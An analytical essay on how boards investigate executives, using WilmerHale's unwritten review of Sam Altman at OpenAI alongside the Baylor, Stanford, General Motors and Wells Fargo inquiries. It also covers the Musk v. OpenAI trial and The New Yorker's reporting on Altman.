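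Two years later The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale's investigation had produced no written report. Ronan Farrow, who wrote the article with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings". Farrow said that many legal experts he interviewed thought this extraordinary and that many people at OpenAI were shocked. He pointed out that WilmerHale had also investigated Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud, and that the public could read hundreds of pages of the results.

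The comparison with Enron and WorldCom is a little unfair because both companies were already bankrupt when those reports came out, so their directors had much less business left to protect. Lawyers for a healthy company often prefer to report orally, especially when it faces lawsuits. Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the announcement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating the company. Both would have wanted a written report. The possibility that there would be no written report was already public, since Bloomberg Law had said in 2023 that a key question was whether the firm would write one.

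These are reasons to keep a report confidential, and perhaps short. They are weaker reasons not to write one, because the company's directors needed a report too. Taylor and Summers are the only people known to have heard the full briefings, and Summers left the board in November 2025. A director who joins today and wants to know why the committee trusted Altman has to rely on someone's memory of conversations in early 2024.

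It is unclear which directors heard the findings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quotes. Farrow thought Altman's statement was untrue but said Altman might have been misinformed. That is plausible, because a committee investigating a chief executive should not tell him whom it has briefed. The accuser is anonymous, so readers cannot weigh that person's motives. A written report with numbered copies and a list of recipients would probably have settled the matter.

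Privilege did not justify leaving out directors who joined later, because they act for the same client as the directors who heard the first briefing, so telling them discloses nothing to an outsider. Altman was a harder case once he rejoined the board, but companies can withhold a special committee's legal advice from a director whose interests conflict with the committee's work.

Some directors told The New Yorker that continuing doubts could create "a need for another investigation". It would be cheaper for the board to first ask WilmerHale to write down what it told the committee. The firm presumably still has its interview notes and the papers from its briefings.

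### What OpenAI published instead

Farrow described OpenAI's publication as an 800-word press release. About half of it is a summary of findings issued by the special committee. WilmerHale did not sign the summary or provide a letter confirming that it is complete or fair.

Taylor also described the findings to reporters on a Zoom call, and his account differs from the summary in two places. OODA Loop quoted him as saying that the review "concluded the board acted in good faith", which the summary does not say. He also said trust had broken down between the old board and "Sam and Greg", whereas OpenAI mentioned only Altman when it described the breakdown. The first difference matters to the former directors because good faith would be a large part of what a court considered, and the second would have been the only published finding about Brockman. Taylor may have been speaking loosely, but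 without a report, outsiders can't tell which version is closer to the lawyers' conclusions.

The press also misread the text. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman", a stronger claim than the phrase "did not mandate removal" supports. A page explaining the review's reasoning would have prevented the mistake.

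The announcement also says the committee expressed confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings", whereas the full board acted on the record that WilmerHale had developed and on the committee's recommendation. D'Angelo, the third director at the time, had voted to remove Altman. The announcement does not say whether he heard the findings in detail before he voted to endorse Altman's return.

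### How a company loses its protection

Besides attorney-client privilege, an investigation has work-product protection, which covers material lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as interview notes. Showing privileged material to any outsider usually waives the privilege. A company can show work product to some outsiders without losing that protection, but not to an opponent or a likely opponent.

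In *SEC v. Herrera* in December 2017, Jonathan Goodman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, rejected the idea, previously held by many lawyers, that they could avoid waiver by speaking instead of handing over documents.

General Cable, a maker of wire and cable, found accounting errors at its Brazilian business and hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate. The lawyers interviewed employees and wrote notes and memos, which were work product. In October 2012 they met SEC staff and described what twelve witnesses had said. Lawyers call this an "oral download". It helps a company show that it is cooperating without giving the regulator a document.

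The company later settled with the SEC, which then sued two of the company's former executives. They asked Morgan Lewis for the interview notes to use in their defence, and the firm refused. Goodman ordered the firm to produce its notes and memos for the twelve interviews. He reasoned that the SEC was an opponent because it had been investigating General Cable, and that the lawyers had given it the substance of particular interviews, not just general impressions. He also found that reading a memo aloud, or summarising it closely, gives the listener much the same thing as a copy.

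The order covered nothing else. Morgan Lewis had also shared information with General Cable's auditor, Deloitte, but Goodman found no waiver there because an auditor is not an opponent in the same sense. Other judges do not have to follow a magistrate judge's decision, but law firms noticed this one, and many now give regulators less detail about individual witnesses.

*Herrera* supports the view that protection depends much more on who receives a report than on whether it is written, although the case is sometimes cited as a reason for boards to avoid written reports. An oral briefing to a committee is privileged because the committee is the client, and a written report to the same directors is equally privileged. Briefing outsiders orally instead of in writing offers little protection. Nvidia's committee now faces this problem because the SEC is reportedly investigating the company's disclosures.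 If Wachtell describes its interviews to the agency, shareholders who sue Nvidia may be able to demand the interview notes.

### Baylor's oral briefing

Baylor, a Baptist university in Texas, tried to combine an oral report with a published summary. In September 2015, after a football player's trial for sexual assault, its board of regents hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to review how the university had handled such complaints. The lawyers interviewed more than 65 people and examined over a million pieces of information, including emails and phone data. In May 2016 they briefed the regents in person and wrote no full report.

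On 26 May Baylor published thirteen pages of "Findings of Fact" and a separate list of 105 recommendations. According to the findings, administrators had discouraged some women from reporting assaults and in one case had retaliated against a woman who did. Football staff had looked into complaints themselves, without training or authority, which added to a perception that football "was above the rules". Baylor announced the same day that it was removing its president, Kenneth Starr, and intended to dismiss the football coach, Art Briles. It also put the athletic director, Ian McCaw, on probation, and he resigned a few days later.

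The findings did not name any of these men. Readers learned that officials had failed and that certain officials were leaving, but had to guess how the two were connected. Briles's supporters demanded the evidence against him, while women suing the university suspected it was blaming the football program for a much wider failure.

The regents then released the evidence piecemeal. In October 2016 they told The Wall Street Journal that 17 women had reported sexual or domestic assaults by 19 players since 2011. In February 2017 three regents quoted coaches' text messages in a court filing responding to a former football official's libel suit. That month the Big 12, Baylor's athletic conference, announced that it would withhold a quarter of the university's share of revenue until an outside review confirmed that Baylor was carrying out its reforms.

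These disclosures did not settle who had done what. In May 2017 Baylor's top lawyer wrote to Briles that the university knew of no case in which someone had reported an assault directly to him, or in which he had discouraged a victim from reporting one. The findings had described failures by the football programme as a whole, so the letter did not contradict them, but few people who read them in 2016 would have expected it. McCaw testified in 2018 that the regents had scapegoated the football programme and its Black players, and that the published findings were misleading. Baylor said the lawyers who made his testimony public had badly distorted the facts. A detailed report might not have ended the dispute, but both sides would have had to address the same account.

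#### What the publication cost in court

The ten women who brought *Doe v. Baylor University* wanted the material behind the findings. Baylor claimed privilege and work-product protection. Federal judge Robert Pitman ruled in August 2017.

Pitman accepted that the communications were originally privileged because Pepper Hamilton had been giving legal advice, even though Baylor had also hired the firm to help restore public trust. But Baylor had disclosed the substance of that advice by publishing a detailed account of what its lawyers had found and recommended. Pitman held that the university could not publish the conclusions and then use privilege to withhold the rest of the investigation from people it was accused of harming. The waiver therefore extended beyond the published pages to other communications about the investigation.

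Baylor largely kept its work-product protection. Pitman let it withhold the lawyers' interview notes and memos because publishing conclusions had not revealed the contents of each interview to an opponent. The women could still question the witnesses about the facts and obtain Baylor's ordinary records, which were never privileged.

The two sides fought over Pepper Hamilton's files for years afterwards. In September 2023, Baylor settled with the women, who by then numbered fifteen. The ruling is a concern for any company that plans to publish a summary, because Baylor lost much of its privilege through a disclosure that was too limited to persuade its critics.

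OpenAI's summary is much shorter and describes no incident, which makes it a weaker basis for such a waiver. A lawyer worried about Baylor's experience might well have advised OpenAI to write it that way. But the vagueness that protects a company in court also makes its summary uninformative to employees.

### Stanford's published report

Stanford University went further in 2023, when it published a full report on its president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne. He is a neuroscientist who had run large laboratories before he took the job. On 29 November 2022, The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that scientists suspected manipulated images in papers he had co-written. The board of trustees set up a special committee within days.

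One member of the committee, the investor Felix Baker, soon stepped down after the newspaper found that his firm held about $18 million of shares in Denali Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded and still helped to direct. Nobody had shown that Baker favoured him, but a finding of fraud could have hurt the investment. The conflict did little damage because the committee carried on without Baker, but it would have done far more if the newspaper had found it after the report came out.

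The remaining trustees hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. He recruited five outside scientists, including Randy Schekman, a Nobel laureate, and Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton. This division of labour was sensible because lawyers can collect emails and question witnesses, but they are not qualified to judge whether one band on a protein blot is a copy of another, or whether a competent laboratory head would have noticed.

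The report came out on 19 July 2023 and covered twelve papers, drawing on more than 50,000 documents and more than 50 interviews. Tessier-Lavigne was a lesser co-author of seven of the papers, and the panel found that he had no real part in producing their disputed data. The important findings therefore concern the five papers on which he was a principal author. The panel saw apparent manipulation of data by other people in at least four of those. The totals for documents and interviews are similar to WilmerHale's, but readers of Stanford's report can see what the investigators did with the material.

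#### Misconduct and failure to correct

Stanford's panel answered several questions that a shorter statement would have run together:

| Question | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Did he falsify data himself? | No |
| Did he know about the manipulation when the papers came out? | No |
| Was he reckless not to notice it? | No; a reasonable scientist in his position could have missed it |
| Did he correct the record properly once people raised concerns? | No, at several points between 2001 and 2021 |
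| Did his laboratories have a wider problem? | Manipulation or poor practice had occurred unusually often, at different institutions |

In its first three answers, the panel cleared him of research misconduct, which under the usual American definition requires someone to act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The fourth concerned what he did after being told of errors, and the panel found that he had failed to correct them "decisively and forthrightly" on four occasions. It gave the dates and set out the evidence in his favour. In 2015, for example, he had sent corrections for two papers to the journal *Science*, which accepted but did not print them. The panel thought he should have followed up.

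Tessier-Lavigne announced his resignation as president the same day. He emphasised, correctly, that the panel had found no fraud by him, and said he would seek to retract three of the five papers and correct the other two. A one-line summary saying that his conduct "did not mandate removal" might also have been accurate. The longer version let Stanford's staff see that he had not cheated and still ask whether he should lead a research university.

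The same approach would suit a dispute about candour. A reviewer could report whether the chief executive knew a statement was wrong when he made it and, if he didn't, whether he corrected it once he found out. Letting directors go on believing an honest mistake is different from lying to them, and a board may want to respond differently.

#### What publication allowed others to test

The argument continued after the report was published. The Stanford Daily had reported claims that Genentech, where Tessier-Lavigne once worked, had found fraud in a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease and kept it quiet. The panel concluded that those claims appeared to be mistaken, though it thought the paper fell below normal standards of rigour. The newspaper replied that some people with relevant knowledge had refused to take part because the investigators would not guarantee them anonymity. That is a serious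 gap, and critics could raise it because they knew from the report what the panel had concluded about the paper and why.

In December 2023 *Nature* retracted the 2009 paper, which Tessier-Lavigne had earlier planned only to correct. The retraction suggests that the paper's problems were serious, though it does not prove the fraud allegation. Readers can go back to the panel's reasoning and decide whether it was too lenient.

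Stanford could publish its findings more easily than OpenAI could. The disputed images had already been published, so an analysis of them revealed little confidential information, and other scientists could repeat it. Altman's accusers describe private conversations and messages, often involving colleagues who still work in the same small industry. OpenAI would have had to leave more out of a published report, but that does not explain why it gave no findings on the specific allegations.

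### Whether privilege rules out publication

Privilege belongs to the client, so a company can give it up and publish the report, even though companies and their lawyers often say that they would like to publish but privilege prevents it. Giving it up may require the company to hand over other material too, but less than *Doe v. Baylor* suggests.

In 2014 General Motors hired the former prosecutor Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. His report ran to more than 300 pages and criticised employees by name. The company gave it to Congress and federal agencies, and a partly redacted version became public. People suing over crashes then demanded the notes and memos from his interviews with more than 200 witnesses.

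In January 2015 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, refused to make General Motors give the plaintiffs its lawyers' interview materials. He ruled that the materials were both privileged and work product, and that General Motors had not waived either protection by releasing the report. He relied partly on a federal rule of evidence under which a waiver made by deliberate disclosure to a federal agency extends to undisclosed material only if fairness requires considering the two together. General Motors was not using the report as evidence in its own defence. It had also given the plaintiffs the company documents that the report cited, so they could check the report without the lawyers' notes.

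Furman and Pitman both protected the interview notes, so they disagreed less than the outcomes suggest, but Baylor lost its privilege over other communications about the investigation. An older ruling also favours publication. Claus von Bülow's lawyer had written a book about his defence, and in 1987 the federal appeals court in New York held that publishing some privileged conversations outside court did not waive privilege over the unpublished ones. A company cannot be sure which approach its judge will take, but it can reduce the risk by not relying on its report in litigation.

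Wells Fargo's independent directors also published a report about the bank's own leaders, in April 2017, while many lawsuits were pending. It ran to more than a hundred pages and covered how employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The directors blamed the former chief executive, John Stumpf, by name for reacting too slowly, and the board took back tens of millions of dollars more in pay from him and another executive. Stumpf had already left, which made this easier, but the directors evidently decided that customers and regulators would not believe a summary of a few paragraphs.

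### Courses between silence and full publication

The most useful compromise is to commission two documents from the start: a factual report that everyone involved expects the company to publish, and a confidential memo of legal advice. In Joan Keller's case, the factual report would give the date and contents of the safety team's email, her reply, what she told the directors the next day and her explanation. It would also state whether the reviewer thought she knew her statement was wrong. The memo would cover whether she had broken her contract, whether the company could recover her bonus and who might sue.

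The lawyers have to keep factual findings separate from legal advice while they are writing. Baylor lost legal protection even though it called its document "Findings of Fact", because a judge looks at whether the text reveals what lawyers told their client. A report written for publication was never meant to be confidential, so releasing it gives up much less protection. The company can also have people who are not giving legal advice establish the facts, as Stanford partly did with its scientists, but it then has a weaker claim to keep their working papers confidential.

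This arrangement does not remove the separate risk of defamation. The reviewer can reduce that risk by quoting documents, printing the executive's reply beside each finding and leaving out unproven allegations. Omitting witnesses' names may not be enough to protect them.

A board that will not publish the facts still has better options than the one OpenAI chose. It can keep a written report and let every current and future director read it in a supervised room. The law firm can sign the public summary, or a retired judge can read the full report and confirm that the summary is fair. The summary can list each main allegation in general terms and whether the evidence supported it, contradicted it or left it unresolved.

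Farrow told The Verge that governments could require written public records of internal investigations like this one, rather than leaving the choice to companies. Such a rule would solve the problem of the missing report, but it might discourage boards from ordering investigations that the law does not require. A narrower rule could require any AI developer that publicly relies on an outside review to keep a written version and show it to all its directors. The company would lose very little legal privilege, because the report would never have to leave the company.

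## How courts and reporters test a review afterwards

Taylor relied on WilmerHale's conclusions when he publicly answered Toner in May 2024. Two years later, as Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI approached trial, Musk asked the judge to stop the company from relying on those conclusions in front of a jury, and she mostly agreed.

### Why a review's conclusion is not proof

American courts prefer testimony from people who saw what happened, because the other side can question them. If someone uses what a person said or wrote outside the courtroom to prove that it is true, that statement is hearsay, and a judge will exclude it unless an exception applies.

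OpenAI's summary contains several layers of hearsay. Witnesses told WilmerHale what they remembered, the lawyers told Taylor and Summers what they had concluded, and the committee condensed that into a few paragraphs. A juror could not judge from those paragraphs how reliable any of those people were. The hearsay rule has exceptions for routine business records and for the findings of many official investigations, but a law firm's one-off inquiry for a private client does not fit easily into either.

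A company could call the lawyers who ran the review as witnesses, but they did not see the events and could mostly repeat what others had told them. They would also have to explain why they believed one witness over another. The other side would then ask for the interview notes, and the company would have to waive privilege or drop its argument. Judges generally don't let a company quote the favourable part of its lawyers' advice and withhold the rest.

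A company's own statements usually count as hearsay when the company offers them to prove its case, but not when an opponent uses them against it. If OpenAI's summary had said that Altman misled the directors, Musk could probably have shown it to the jury, but OpenAI could not have used its summary to prove that he hadn't. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to publish as few damaging findings as it can, so a summary without any is only weak evidence that the lawyers made none.

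### What the judge decided about WilmerHale

On 25 March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers partly granted Musk's request to exclude evidence about the review (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Musk had argued that the evidence would unfairly prejudice the jury, that it contained hearsay, and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. The judge allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied.

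Her reason was mainly practical. She thought it "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organisation would rely on its lawyers, so jurors could hear that OpenAI had. But if OpenAI described the investigation's scope or nature to strengthen its case, the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Jurors would have to learn who chose the lawyers, whom they interviewed and what they left out before deciding how much weight to give the conclusion.

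She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, none of which is a WilmerHale report: the resolutions for adoption, the press release announcing the results, two exhibits of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati.

In her order, the judge did not find that WilmerHale was careless or biased, or that it reached the wrong answer, although a headline such as Atkins's *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) could suggest that she faulted the review. Musk had complained about selective disclosure, but she did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege by publishing its summary.

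The judge was just as strict with the conclusions of public officials, who had no stake in Altman's job. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had looked into OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation and had not objected to it. OpenAI's witnesses could mention the company's negotiations with the attorneys general but not the outcome. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so jurors would have heard only OpenAI's side of talks held outside court, and Musk's lawyers would have had no official to question.

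Gonzalez Rogers also excluded some of Musk's evidence under the same rules. She kept out a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal, and the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it, because the article's author would not be a witness. She let Musk's lawyers use Toner's answers about the article in The Economist because Toner had helped write it and could answer for its contents.

Under the order, if one side raised an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider the exclusion. Lawyers could also use excluded material to challenge a witness's testimony, after discussing it with the judge. Therefore, if Musk's lawyers had told jurors that nobody independent had ever looked into the old board's complaints, OpenAI would have had a strong argument for introducing the review as evidence.

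Taylor, who had overseen the review, finished testifying on the morning of 12 May, and Altman testified next, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The order allowed Taylor to tell the jury that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that an independent firm had investigated it.

### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk's lawyers had begun collecting evidence about Altman's dismissal long before the trial. In July 2025 the magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it. Hixson agreed that the documents were relevant to Musk's claims about fraud and a charitable trust, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. The likely connection is that the nonprofit's board was supposed to hold the business to its mission, so the board's reasons for dismissing Altman might show whether he had respected that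 mission.

Hixson also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, MLex reported. Musk had to produce documents supporting his claim that OpenAI had broken a contract with him. OpenAI denied that the contract had existed.

OpenAI's 2024 summary described no incidents. By the end of the trial, named witnesses had publicly made specific allegations about ChatGPT's launch, safety reviews and Altman's investments, and Altman had replied under oath. The lawsuit also helped Altman, because OpenAI's lawyer got Sutskever to admit how much of his memo was second-hand.

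A single answer under oath can also lead to evidence that nobody knew to ask for, as when Sutskever's deposition led to the Brockman memo. Hixson also ordered Sutskever to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI, according to MLex.

The trial made witnesses' interests public. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for challenging his plans to race towards advanced AI. Musk's lawyer then had Achiam confirm that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, KTVU reported. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled before the trial that Zilis's relationship with Musk was "highly relevant" to her credibility, and that jurors could hear about xAI, a competitor Musk had founded. WilmerHale may have weighed its own witnesses' interests just as carefully, but readers cannot tell because the summary does not name the witnesses.

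Cross-examination works less well when lawyers ask about character instead of events. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether people Altman did business with would think he had misled them, Altman said he could not answer for other people. Almost any witness would have replied similarly. Molo then told him that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words". His qualification was fair, since press reports quoted her slightly differently, but the exchange did not help establish whether anyone had lied. Questions about a dated message and what he had meant by it would have tested him much better.

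Each side in a lawsuit also looks for what will help it win. Musk wanted to show that Altman had betrayed a charity. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had sued too late and had once wanted to control the company himself. Neither needed to establish how many of Altman's statements to his directors were accurate, which a reviewer of his candour would most want to know.

### A verdict about deadlines

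On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They found that he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach failed too, because it depended on the main claim.

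A statute of limitations sets how long someone can wait before suing, partly because memories fade and records disappear. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing.

Those questions had very little to do with Altman's candour. The cut-off dates for Musk's claims ranged from 5 August 2021 to 5 August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the board dismissed Altman a year later. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without deciding whether to believe Altman, Toner, McCauley, Murati or Sutskever about the disputes that led to the dismissal.

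Fortune, citing CNBC, correctly reported that the judge agreed with the jury that Altman and OpenAI were not liable. But the reason was that the plaintiff sued too late, so the verdict did not clear them of the alleged conduct.

Even a verdict on the merits would probably have left open whether the chief executive had been candid with his directors. Jurors would have had to decide whether Musk's $38 million in donations created a charitable trust, whether the defendants breached it, and whether they unjustly enriched themselves. Whether a chief executive kept his promises to a donor does not show whether he was honest with his directors.

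Musk said on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. According to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thought it "very rare" that anyone could appeal over a deadline, because deadlines are usually clear rules. If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on his claims, in which OpenAI could again ask to use WilmerHale's review. The appeals judges would have no reason to decide for themselves whether Altman had been honest with his board.

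### How The New Yorker investigated

The New Yorker published its own investigation of Altman's trustworthiness on 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial began. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had worked on it for about eighteen months. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) gives its length as more than 16,000 words, which is about twenty times the length of OpenAI's announcement of the WilmerHale result.

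Farrow told The Verge that they had interviewed well over a hundred people. They also obtained internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some sources spoke anonymously, but others who were at first wary of being quoted were speaking openly by the end.

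Altman cooperated with the reporting. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, David Remnick, the magazine's editor, said there had been six conversations with Altman, and Farrow said there had been more than a dozen contacts during the final fact-check. Farrow said he left some material out because Altman persuaded him that it was sensationalist, even if true. OpenAI's former directors dismissed Altman without giving him a similar chance to respond.

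Marantz said they found "not one smoking gun", only a pattern of smaller incidents, some of them trivial. In one, colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player but turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. A reviewer should give a story like that almost no weight, because many honest people exaggerate about games. The article's more serious allegations, which Altman's critics also raised at the trial, concerned hidden financial interests and misleading statements to directors and executives about safety testing.

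The reporters also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life that rivals had been spreading. They found no evidence for the rumours and reported that in the article. This helped Altman in a way that WilmerHale's review could not have done unless OpenAI had chosen to publish both the rumours and what the review found about them.

#### How Altman and OpenAI replied

Altman told the reporters that the behaviour his critics described came from a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict. He acknowledged that this had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, and said that he had changed. In court five weeks later, he spoke of "misunderstandings" with the board. The two accounts are compatible, but he conceded more about his own part in the first. He had good reason to choose his words more carefully in court, where he was a defendant facing a claim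 for billions of dollars.

OpenAI disputed or played down some episodes. Critics inside the company alleged that its leaders had once considered selling advanced AI to governments by having the United States, China and Russia bid against one another. OpenAI answered that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and it never carried the idea out.

Another dispute concerned the company's own records. Farrow told The Verge that a director had apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit but was recorded as abstaining. A lawyer at the meeting had reportedly warned that a vote against could bring too much scrutiny. OpenAI denies this account. If Farrow's sources are right, an investigator who relied on the minutes would get the director's position wrong, and only someone who attended the meeting could correct the mistake.

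### What each method can find

| | WilmerHale's review | Musk's lawsuit | The New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About three months | About 21 months from filing to verdict | About 18 months |
| Witnesses | Dozens, without names in the summary | Named witnesses under oath | More than 100 people, some anonymous |
| Documents | More than 30,000, with the company's help | Those that the parties found or judges ordered people to produce | Those that the reporters could obtain |
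| Altman's account | Not published | Public testimony and cross-examination | Repeated interviews |
| What the public received | A short company summary | Testimony and the exhibits the judge allowed | A long article |
| Result on his candour with the board | No explicit finding | No ruling | A detailed case, for readers to judge |

Reporters have no client who can limit their questions or decide what they publish, so they can investigate the review itself. Farrow and Marantz were able to find out and publish that WilmerHale had written no report, which the firm was unlikely to announce. Reporters can also promise a source anonymity without asking a company's permission, and wait until people are ready to talk. WilmerHale interviewed witnesses in the months after Altman had defeated the board that removed him. By 2026, some investors who had helped bring him back were telling reporters that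 they would have been more worried had they known the full allegations.

A law firm with the company's cooperation can read records that reporters have not seen. Reporters usually see a message because someone wanted them to see it. They can ask for the reply, but they cannot search Altman's mailbox for it. The lawyers can also interview everyone who attended a meeting, including people who noticed nothing wrong. Reporters can approach the same people, but employees with no complaints have little reason to risk their jobs by answering.

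Farrow said that a "significant majority" of the people the reporters interviewed thought Altman's honesty was a concern. The interviewees were not a representative sample, because the reporters sought out people who knew about the dispute, and those with a grievance are more likely to return a call.

A board can also act on what its lawyers tell it by questioning the chief executive again, restricting his powers or dismissing him, whereas a magazine has to rely on others to act. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) ended *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast discussion of the article, by asking whether any of the legal issues it raised could change OpenAI's course. Farrow pointed out to The Verge that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use section 220 to demand records of what the board knew. They may not get much about the review, though, because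 WilmerHale delivered its findings orally.

The three inquiries are also less independent of one another than they look, because all of them probably drew on Sutskever's memo. An allegation that appears in both a court transcript and a magazine may come from a single screenshot that Murati provided. Amodei's notes provide more independent evidence, because he left OpenAI before the disputes of 2022 and 2023 and wrote about an earlier period. However, he now runs a competitor.
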